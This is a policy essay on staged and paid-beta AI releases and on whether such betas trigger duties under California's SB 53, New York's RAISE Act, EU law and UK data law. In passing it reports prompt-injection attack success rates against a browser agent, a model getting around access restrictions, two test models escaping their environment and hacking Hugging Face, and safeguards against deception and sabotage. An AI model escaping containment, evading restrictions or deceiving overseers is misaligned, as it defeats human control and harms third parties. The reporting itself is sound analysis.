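The tests differ, so the last column makes the progress look simpler than it was. In November, Anthropic made a fairer comparison by running the same automated attacker against the old and new versions. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Sonnet 4 with the original safeguards and 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the new ones. Anthropic said these improvements had informed its decision to widen access, but warned that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

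Total harm can rise even when the rate of successful attacks falls. The rate had fallen by a factor of nearly eight, but if each user faced as many attacks as before, the total number of successful attacks would still rise once the extension had more than about 8,000 users. Max almost certainly has more subscribers than that.

The November figure of 1.4% also understated the risk that a skilled attacker posed to Max subscribers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that its newer models had reached a 0% attack success rate on the old test, even without the extra safeguards, so the company replaced it with a harder one. On the new test, attacks on Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards from November 2025 succeeded 16.7% of the time, about twelve times the rate that Anthropic had reported when it opened the beta. Anthropic had also changed other parts of the set-up,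 but stronger attacks are probably the main reason for the increase.

This is still the best example among these releases of a company using evidence to decide when to widen access. Anthropic measured the danger, reduced it, published the results and replaced the test when it became too easy. But it never said in advance how low the rate had to be before it would widen access. In August 2025 it wanted to get the figures "much closer to zero", which could have meant 5% or 0.05%.

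### GPT-6 Luna and teenagers

OpenAI began giving GPT-6 Luna to free users on 8 October 2026, although the model had done worse than its predecessor on a test of, roughly, whether it encourages users under 18 to depend on it emotionally. It scored 0.734, down from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna, according to 量子位's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's safety document. If the score is the share of acceptable answers, unacceptable ones rose from about 7% to 27%. Such tests usually use difficult conversations, so the rate in ordinary chats is probably much lower.

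In the same report, GPT-6 had lower results on self-harm, gore and sexual content but improved in other areas. GPT-6 Luna resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it made fewer factual errors than the previous Luna by almost every measure. When it met an access restriction, it got around it 15.9% of the time, less often than its predecessor. Someone who cared mostly about factual errors could reasonably have called it the safer model.

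OpenAI published the results in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card dated 7 October, the day before free access began as scheduled. It has a section on users under 18, which parents could have read in time, but few parents read system cards.

Releasing the new Luna a little later would have made little difference to free users, since they already had GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI could also have delayed it only for teenagers. If it had a separate minimum score for minors, it could give adults the new model and keep accounts it believes belong to minors on the old one until the new model meets that minimum. It couldn't base this decision on an average over all tests, because better factual accuracy for adults can hide worse behaviour towards minors.

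The protections around the model were also in doubt. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated 7 October 2026, rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI announced a version for teenagers in August. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no alert reached the parent. The institute tested ChatGPT before free users got GPT-6 Luna, so the results don't cover that model, but they suggest that OpenAI couldn't count on parental alerts to make up for a lower score.

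### A rule for widening access

In *Staged release*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch observed that the term has no precise meaning for models that stay on a developer's servers. It might mean releasing a weaker version first, or starting with fewer users or features. For the most capable models, he tentatively suggested withholding fine-tuning and powerful scaffolding (software that helps a model carry out longer tasks) at first, and using the narrow release to find and fix problems. Alternatively, a developer could give fuller access to trusted users, or to a group of untrusted users small enough to monitor closely, provided it does "actually monitor them closely".

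Stein-Perlman wrote that he had just made up his proposal, and that staged release mattered less than most of what he wanted from developers. If a new model is only slightly better than what people already have, a gradual release prevents little. It is also unnecessary if the developer tests thoroughly, leaves a margin for error, resists jailbreaks and monitors use, though he doubted that any company did all of this well.

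He was writing before models had shown warning signs of dangerous abilities, and he expected staged release to become more important once they did. Models now show those signs. OpenAI treats even GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of its three models, as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology, so his argument for staged release is stronger today than when he made it.

A reader objected that users usually choose the scaffolding, so a developer would struggle to withhold it. Another replied that a developer can prevent some kinds of scaffolding for a short time by offering the model only through its own interface, or through an API with usage limits and monitoring. A beta inside a chatbot limits scaffolding fairly well, as long as the developer doesn't open the API on the same day.

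The Chrome pilot fits the proposal because 1,000 people are few enough to watch, and Mythos fits because Anthropic reserved the fuller version for users it had checked. X's paywall doesn't fit because its subscribers were numerous and unvetted. Stein-Perlman doesn't say when to widen a narrow release. A usable rule needs a measure, a threshold, a minimum amount of use and someone with the power to stop the release.

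The developer should measure the harm that the release might cause, such as successful attacks or unauthorised purchases, and has to make the test harder as its models improve. The threshold should depend on the size of the next group. Suppose a developer tries a browser agent with 1,000 people who each give it ten tasks a day, and wants to expand to 10,000 people. It decides beforehand to accept at most ten serious mistakes a day. The larger group will give the agent 100,000 tasks a day, so the threshold is one serious mistake in 10,000 tasks.

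By the rule of 3, the pilot then needs at least 30,000 checked tasks without a serious mistake. It produces 10,000 tasks a day, so this takes three days if the developer checks them all and 60 days if the developer checks only 5%.

An agent whose true rate of serious mistakes is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the threshold, still has about a 26% chance of making at least one in those 30,000 tasks. The developer should decide in advance how to respond if that happens. It could fix the fault and start counting again, or collect more tasks to get a better estimate. If it decides afterwards, it will be tempted to call the mistake a fluke.

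Suppose the developer next wants a million users, who would give the agent 10 million tasks a day. Ten serious mistakes a day would now be a rate of one in a million, and showing this would take 3 million tasks without a mistake. The original 1,000 people would need 300 days to produce that many tasks, but 10,000 people would need only 30. The developer therefore has a good reason to widen access in several steps, with each group producing the evidence needed to admit the next.

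Counting tasks isn't enough for harms that develop slowly or affect people who aren't in the pilot, such as teenagers. The count should also restart when the model changes substantially, or when the next group gets a different model, as free users did with GPT-6 Luna.

Whoever can stop a release shouldn't also be responsible for its launch date or subscriber numbers. OpenAI's expert testers felt uneasy about the flattering GPT-4o update, but the company launched it because the ratings were good. Someone outside the product team might have held it back, but only if they had the authority to overrule the people who wanted to launch.

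Authority needs to be paired with a clear measure. In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline to comply with a government directive. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert, reviewed an analysis of research on the model and, according to O'Brien, found no risks beyond those of other public models. If the government had published the test Fable failed and the score it needed, Anthropic would have known what to fix, and critics like Stamos could have checked whether the decision was justified.

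## Whether a paid beta counts as deployment under AI laws

Developers mostly set their own conditions for widening access to a model, but since January 2026 California has required them to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model (roughly, one of the largest and most expensive models). If a paid beta counts as deployment, its first subscribers should be able to read the report on the day they get access. Otherwise, the company can wait until the wider release to publish it.

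No court or official appears to have ruled on whether a paid beta counts as deployment. The wording of California's law supports treating most paid betas as deployments, and that of the EU's law supports it more strongly.

### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the provisions of SB 1047 that legislators left out of SB 53, including compulsory shutdown controls, yearly outside audits and fines tied to the cost of training.

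SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. Companies choose and publish their own safety practices, and the state checks their claims. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls this a "very light-touch approach".

The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A cluster of 100,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 12 days to reach that total. Later training counts toward the total, so if a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ to prepare it for a beta, the beta version is above the threshold even though the original model was below it. Outsiders can rarely check whether a model is above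 the threshold, because developers seldom publish the number of operations they used.

Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it, such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by including all of this information in a system card.

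SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property through a weapon, a cyberattack or crime committed without human supervision, or a model that escapes control. A report could satisfy the law without mentioning flattery or bad medical advice. Even if it came out on time, it might not help a subscriber decide whether to let a chatbot read her email.

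SB 53 also leaves the choice of tests to the developer. A large company must write, publish and follow a safety framework, but a company that commits to little testing in its framework can publish a short report. The law is therefore better at exposing unpublished results than at making a company run tests it would rather skip.

### Applying the definition to a beta

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

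Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a new model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It offers the model to everyone on its $300-a-month plan, calls it an early beta, asks for criticism and changes it every few days.

1. The model is new and above the threshold, so SB 53 applies to it.
2. The subscribers are third parties, because they don't belong to the company.
3. They ask the model questions, which is use. The definition has no minimum number of users and no exception for products labelled beta.
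4. The company has therefore deployed the model, unless its primary purpose in giving them access was to develop or evaluate it.

Only the last step is really in doubt for this company, but other betas raise problems at earlier steps. SB 53 requires reports on new models and substantially modified versions of old ones. A new product built around a model that is already public, such as Anthropic's Cowork, which was a new way of using Claude, is probably neither. An agent that can delete a subscriber's files may therefore need no new report, although the risk to the subscriber has clearly changed.

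Frequent updates make it harder to say when another report is due. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to require a new one. A company that updates its beta every few days therefore partly sets its own threshold for reporting.

Staff betas are easier to classify than paid ones. In the Grok 4.5 staff beta, SpaceX's employees were insiders because their company had merged with xAI. Tesla is a separate company, so its employees may have been third parties, but xAI could plausibly argue that they had access mainly to test the model.

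### Evaluation or sale

A company can reasonably argue that its beta is an evaluation, because it tells subscribers that the product is unfinished, asks them what is wrong with it and changes the model in response. It may also train the model on their conversations, which is clearly development.

xAI describes public use in much this way. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote to comply with SB 53, gives Grok's availability on X as an example of "evaluating use in real-world environments". According to the framework, xAI monitors people's interactions with Grok there, and this speeds up its work on finding and reducing risks.

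There is also a good reason for the exclusion. Having to publish a report whenever it showed a model to an outsider might lead a company to show unfinished models to fewer outsiders. It would be perverse for a transparency law to discourage testing like that of an early version of Grok 4.20, which xAI let outside evaluators test, mainly for catastrophic risks.

Unlike those evaluators, subscribers have paid to use the model for their own work, have no test plan, and don't have to report findings to the company. Few of them will. A company that includes a new model in its most expensive plan may well want feedback, but it is also selling the plan.

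If asking for feedback were enough to turn a release into an evaluation, hardly any chatbot would ever count as deployed, and the duty to report would almost disappear. Developers collect ratings on their finished chatbots too, and often train on those conversations. xAI's own example of evaluation is Grok on X, which is open to the general public. A court would probably reject the feedback argument, because SB 53 directs courts to read the law liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to give the public timely information.

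The law is less clear about whose purpose counts. "Making a frontier model available" for some purpose most naturally refers to the developer's. But any developer can say it wanted to learn, so a court would need other evidence of purpose, such as how the company chose the users, what it asked them to do and how it advertised the beta.

One way to identify the primary purpose of a release is to ask whether the company would still have given access without the feedback, and whether it would have done so without the money. OpenAI would have had no reason to give SecureBio early access to GPT-5.5 if it hadn't wanted the test results. A company that charges $300 a month would probably keep selling the plan even if subscribers never gave feedback.

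Small pilots are harder to classify. If Anthropic had run its Claude for Chrome pilot with a new frontier model, it could have argued fairly convincingly that evaluation was the main purpose, even though the 1,000 volunteers paid for their subscriptions. OpenAI easily avoided this legal uncertainty with GPT-5.6 Sol by publishing a preview version of the system card while only trusted partners had access.

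On balance, a paid beta that anyone can join looks like a deployment under SB 53. This is an interpretation of the text and doesn't establish that any company has broken the law. For example, xAI dated its card for Grok 4.20 seven weeks after the beta began. To prove a violation, the state would still have to show that the model was above the threshold, that the beta was a deployment, and that xAI hadn't published the required information elsewhere.

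The definition of deployment can also affect when a company's own safety limits apply. Under xAI's December 2025 framework, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before "system deployment". If a beta isn't a deployment, a company could argue that such a limit doesn't apply yet, even though subscribers might misuse the model to harm others.

It is easier to tell when a different California law applies. As CalMatters summarises it, developers must publish documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system "publicly available to Californians for use". A beta on a plan that any Californian can buy seems to meet that description, even if the developer is releasing it as a test.

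### Who could settle the question

Only California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking SB 53's reporting rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. About 3,300 subscribers to a $300-a-month plan pay that much in a month. A large developer could easily afford the fine, though it might care more about the publicity.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement doesn't cover "deploy". Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general make rules about definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but legislators removed that power. Settling whether a paid beta counts as deployment will therefore probably require a lawsuit or an amendment.

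*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists other basic questions California still has to settle in implementing the law, such as which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53, in February 2026, concerned whether a company had followed its own framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level. Sam Altman less cautiously called it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

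The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore the law. The group said the framework required certain safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before deployment. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these safeguards as meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

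OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

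The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

If high cyber risk alone was enough to require the safeguards, OpenAI's autonomy tests don't help its case. If the framework also required long-range autonomy, the dispute depends on those tests, and OpenAI has admitted that it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Good faith may not protect the company either, because SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no matching excuse for failing to follow a framework. Still, a court would probably hesitate to punish a company for breaking a genuinely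 unclear rule.

OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by changing its framework, which SB 53 allows as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding had become public by early December. The office is investigating OpenAI over a separate matter. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in that investigation, which includes an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

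Both sides in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute accepted that the model was deployed, because OpenAI described it as "being deployed" in the safety report it published with the model. The dispute therefore doesn't help decide whether a beta counts as deployment.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The attack exposed a gap in how SB 53 covers models before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the law's disclosure rules did not cover the incident and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and a broader bill, criticised SB 53 in an interview for *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

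In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious security incidents. If California agreed, a company would gain less by calling its beta an evaluation. But this monitoring wouldn't give subscribers a safety report, so the definition of "deploy" would still matter to them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed negotiated amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments changed so much that older summaries are unreliable. The original bill would have banned deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

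The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" as California's law does, with the same exclusion and the same deadline for the report, so the same arguments about a paid beta apply. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and individuals can't sue under the Act.

New York could settle the question more easily, however, because the Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement it. The office could announce that a beta open to any subscriber is a deployment, without waiting for a court case.

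One New York duty applies whether or not the beta is a deployment. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company, its main owners and the people officials can contact, for example if something goes wrong in a beta, but it contains no information about the model's safety.

California and New York also require developers to report critical safety incidents, whether or not they have deployed the model. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. The incidents have to be extreme, such as a loss of control that injures someone, so ordinary beta faults don't count.

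Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All these state laws could be short-lived. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a broader trigger, "placing on the market". Under Article 3, a company does this when it first makes a model available in the EU, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that sells beta access to people in France is commercially supplying a model for use in the EU.

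The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines list examples of placing a model on the market, including building it into a chatbot that people can reach through a website or mobile app.

The Act exempts research, testing and development only until the developer supplies the model commercially. It has no "primary purpose" test that would let a sale count as research. Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and people who use a chatbot for their jobs are using it in those conditions.

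The rules on real-world testing don't fit chatbots perfectly, because they mainly concern high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Article 60 lets a company test such a system on people before selling it, under strict conditions. These include a plan approved by the authorities, the informed consent of the people involved, and a time limit that is normally six months. EU legislators thus allowed something like a beta, but with far more supervision than when a company just adds a beta label and a warning about mistakes.

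The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the Commission can also designate models trained with less. The imaginary cluster that took 12 days to reach California's threshold would pass the EU's in about 28 hours.

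Developers of these models have to assess and reduce the risks. They can show that they have done so by following the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs it agrees to give the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" on the risks and safeguards by the time it places the model on the market. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and provides an interim version on time.

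The Model Report goes to officials, and the Code requires a public summary only where one is needed to deal with the risks. A subscriber in Paris may therefore be better protected than one in Los Angeles but no better informed. An official who reads the report can at least ask why a test is missing, which few subscribers could do.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, far more than California's $1 million.

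A developer can postpone its EU duties by keeping a beta out of the EU, where users also had to wait for ChatGPT agent and dots. American subscribers then take the risk of using the product early. If the developer finishes its tests during the delay, European users get a better-tested product.

### Promises about public releases

Before these laws existed, companies had made voluntary commitments about reporting. The 2023 White House commitments, which critics accused Google of breaking with Gemini 2.5 Pro, cover "all new significant model public releases". That seems to include a beta on a plan anyone can buy, but not one limited to a few vetted testers. The commitments set no deadline, so a late report on a paid beta, such as OpenAI's on deep research, is hard to call a breach of their terms.

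The companies that signed these promises also intended them to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A company could now argue that SB 53 and the EU AI Act have replaced them, but that argument would be weak for a model below the legal thresholds, or for risks such as bias that SB 53's reports don't cover.

In Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before "deploying" them, and to be open about how they did it. The commitments don't define deployment or set a deadline for publishing this information. If a paid beta counts as deployment, a company breaks its promise by starting tests only after subscribers have the model, but has arguably kept it if it finishes the tests beforehand and publishes them two months later.

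The newest voluntary arrangement comes from a US executive order of June 2026, which called for a framework under which officials could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July.

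It is unclear whether "release" includes a paid beta. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Suppose a company opens a beta on 1 March and releases the model generally on 1 May. Officials could examine the model from 30 January if the 30 days lead up to the beta, but they might not see it until 1 April if the 30 days lead up to the general release. By then, anyone who paid $300 could have been using the model for a month.

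### What triggers each duty

The table assumes a new model above the relevant threshold, a large developer and a beta open to anyone who buys the plan.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Does the paid beta count? | What the developer owes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Probably, but no known ruling | A public report by the time of deployment | In force since January 2026 |
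| California's training-data law | Making a system publicly available to Californians | Very probably | Public documentation of training data | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, report | Deploying, with the same definition as California's | Probably, and the state can make rules | A public report by the time of deployment | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, disclosure statement | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | Yes, whatever its purpose | A statement of ownership and contacts | Starts 1 January 2027 |
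| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | Placing a model on the EU market | Very probably, if people in the EU can buy it | A Model Report to the AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| White House commitments, 2023 | A significant public release | Probably | A public report, with no deadline | Voluntary, and partly overtaken by law |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Deploying, which they don't define | Unclear | A risk assessment beforehand, and openness about it with no deadline | Voluntary |
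| US framework, June 2026 | A planned release of a top model | Unclear | Government access up to 30 days earlier | Voluntary on paper, with details unpublished |

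## Duties owed to the first users and to third parties

The duty to publish a safety report in California and New York depends on whether a beta counts as deployment. UK data protection law has no such condition. A company must assess the risk before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk, even if only subscribers can use the product. My AI on Snapchat is the best-documented case of this rule affecting a paid chatbot beta.

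### My AI on Snapchat

Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. On 27 February, it launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to paying Snapchat+ subscribers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later investigated the launch. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap sometimes releases features on Snapchat+ first to see how its most engaged users receive them.

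Snap dated its first data protection impact assessment 24 February, three days before the launch. Such an assessment describes how a company will use personal data, what harm this could do and how to reduce that harm. Snap revised the document on 13 April and gave My AI to all UK users on 19 April. It had asked in March to meet the ICO, with My AI on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the wider release.

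A paid plan might seem likely to keep teenagers out. Snap's UK figures show the opposite.

| Group | Period | Share aged 13–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of Snapchat | Reported in May 2024 | 14.5% |
| Daily users with Snapchat+ | March 2023 | 25.5% |
| Daily users of My AI, while only subscribers had it | 1 March to 18 April 2023 | 35.5% |
| Monthly users of My AI | April 2023, when everyone got it | 13% |

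The last figure is for monthly users and the others are for daily users, so the comparison is rough. The ICO also removed the underlying numbers from the published decision. The number of teenagers using My AI almost certainly rose in April, although their share fell.

In its first four assessments, Snap rated the risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" even after its safeguards, and marked that risk as "accepted". It also noted that the other risks would be "compounded" for this age group. But the first two assessments, which Snap wrote before the two releases, listed no extra protection for teenagers.

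When the ICO asked informally to see the assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating as it learned from the launch. The ICO formally demanded every version on 19 May and had complete copies of all four by 5 June. The law requires an adequate assessment before a company starts using the data. Snap was right that the assessment should change as a company learns from a beta, but an unfinished version can still be good enough to show a regulator.

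In a preliminary enforcement notice issued on 6 October 2023, the ICO provisionally found that Snap had launched My AI without an adequate assessment. Among other gaps, Snap had not properly explained how it used conversations for advertising, or considered the risks of large-scale handling of sensitive information, such as a user's ethnicity or sexual orientation. The ICO proposed to make Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had approved a better assessment.

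Snap sent a fifth assessment on 22 November. It described seven risks and gave reasons for its ratings, whereas earlier versions had often given a single word. It also listed measures for teenagers. Snap told OpenAI's model whether a user was under 18 so it could answer suitably, advised teenagers to speak to an adult if they were unsure about an answer, and let parents see whether their child was using My AI. By February 2024 parents could also switch My AI off.

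In its final decision, dated 21 May 2024, the ICO concluded that Snap's fifth assessment complied with the law as of 22 November 2023. The November date was almost nine months after the first subscribers got My AI and seven months after everyone else did.

The ICO also considered whether Snap should have consulted it before the launch, as the law requires when a high risk remains after safeguards. Snap replied that it had rated the risk to teenagers "high" by mistake and had judged it to be "medium", and a senior executive signed a statement saying so. The ICO accepted this and found no breach, but noted that the error had remained through four versions of a process that Snap called rigorous.

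The ICO made no final finding on whether the assessment Snap had at launch was adequate, so it neither found the launch illegal nor cleared it. It did not fine Snap, test the chatbot's answers or examine whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law. It also did not endorse Snap's reasoning. For example, it took no view on Snap's conclusion that people would probably be more guarded with My AI than with an ordinary search service.

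Stephen Almond, who signed the decision, called the case a "warning shot for industry" in the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024). He said companies had to assess risks thoroughly before bringing products to market. The investigation improved My AI, particularly for teenagers, but it is less impressive as a deterrent because Snap kept the chatbot running throughout and met the standard only after the regulator threatened to stop it.

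### The EU's duty to assess a feature first

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks" every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children or to users' mental health. They must also do a separate assessment before deploying a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

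A beta label doesn't remove this duty. Suppose a platform with 100 million EU users gives 50,000 subscribers an image editor and lets them post the results. Only 1 user in 2,000 would have the tool, but anyone on the platform could see the pictures, and anyone with a photograph online could appear in them. The DSA sets no numerical threshold for "critical impact", so the company might argue that such a small test can't have one. That argument would be fairly good for a tool that drafts private notes but very poor for this image editor.

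Grok is the best test of the rule so far. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into how X had added Grok's features to its platform, after people used them to make sexualised images of women and children. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk assessment before deploying Grok features with a critical impact.

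Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the DSA assessed Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because the legal and technical links between the two make Grok either part of X or a "related system", though X might say that Grok is a separate service from another company.

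The annual reports don't mention a special assessment, but X may still have done one, because that document goes to the Commission and X didn't have to include it in an annual report. The Commission can find out by asking X for the document and checking the date.

The European Commission has not announced a decision in the Grok case. Its list of enforcement steps showed no preliminary findings about Grok as of late July, and Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December. The Commission did accept an action plan from X in July, but the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) shows that the plan dealt with transparency and researchers' access to data.

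The European Commission's decision on Grok could take years. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took about 31 months, until 3 December 2026, to reach the preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At the same pace, X would receive the Commission's preliminary view on Grok in the second half of 2028, when Grok's users will probably have moved on to several newer models.

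In the Meta case, the Commission found that Meta's assessment was inadequate because the company hadn't properly judged how likely and severe the harm was, and hadn't studied tactics scammers used repeatedly. By that standard, a general paragraph about "inappropriate images" would hardly be enough for Grok. X would need to have considered the obvious possibility that people would ask Grok to undress someone in a photograph. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

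### What ChatGPT's designation adds

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI has four months to comply. By January 2027 it must assess and reduce the spread of illegal content and risks to minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

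These duties cover problems that California's SB 53 does not, such as a chatbot that feeds a user's delusion. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) adds that OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits and that approved researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for its search function, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine call ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. They see a case for treating the chat function as a system related to search, in which case OpenAI would have to assess it too.

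A paid beta raises the practical question of whether OpenAI can give a new model to Pro subscribers in France before finishing an assessment. If the model also chooses and summarises sources for ChatGPT's search, OpenAI would struggle to argue that search risks are irrelevant. That argument would be stronger for a feature that only rewrites a user's own text. The Commission may have to settle this case by case.

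A company whose chatbot is below the threshold of 45 million EU users does not have to carry out any of these extra assessments, however risky the beta is. The first subscribers may not see the special assessment, because the DSA requires the company to send it to officials.

### Whether subscribers are test subjects

Most paid betas fall outside the rules on experiments on people, even though they seem like such experiments: subscribers pay for a product whose risks the developer doesn't fully know, and the developer studies what happens. The main US rules apply to research that the federal government funds or conducts, and they define research as work designed to contribute to general knowledge. A company that only wants to improve its own chatbot usually isn't doing research in that sense.

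Researchers normally have to tell people what a study involves, get their voluntary consent, submit the plan to an independent ethics board and let participants leave without penalty. These rules rest on principles that an American commission set out in the *Belmont Report* (1979), after a scandal over a study that left Black men with syphilis untreated.

OpenAI has worked both with and without research ethics review. An ethics board approved its study with MIT of how chatbot use affects well-being, and the 981 participants volunteered. A month after that study came out, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o to hundreds of millions of people without asking for their consent. The release was probably riskier than the study, but it didn't need an ethics board's approval because it was a product update.

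In 2012, Facebook changed the mix of positive and negative posts that 689,003 users saw, to test whether this affected the mood of what they wrote. When the researchers published the results in 2014, they argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. The journal later printed an expression of concern, noting that Facebook's methods might not have met the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting users opt out.

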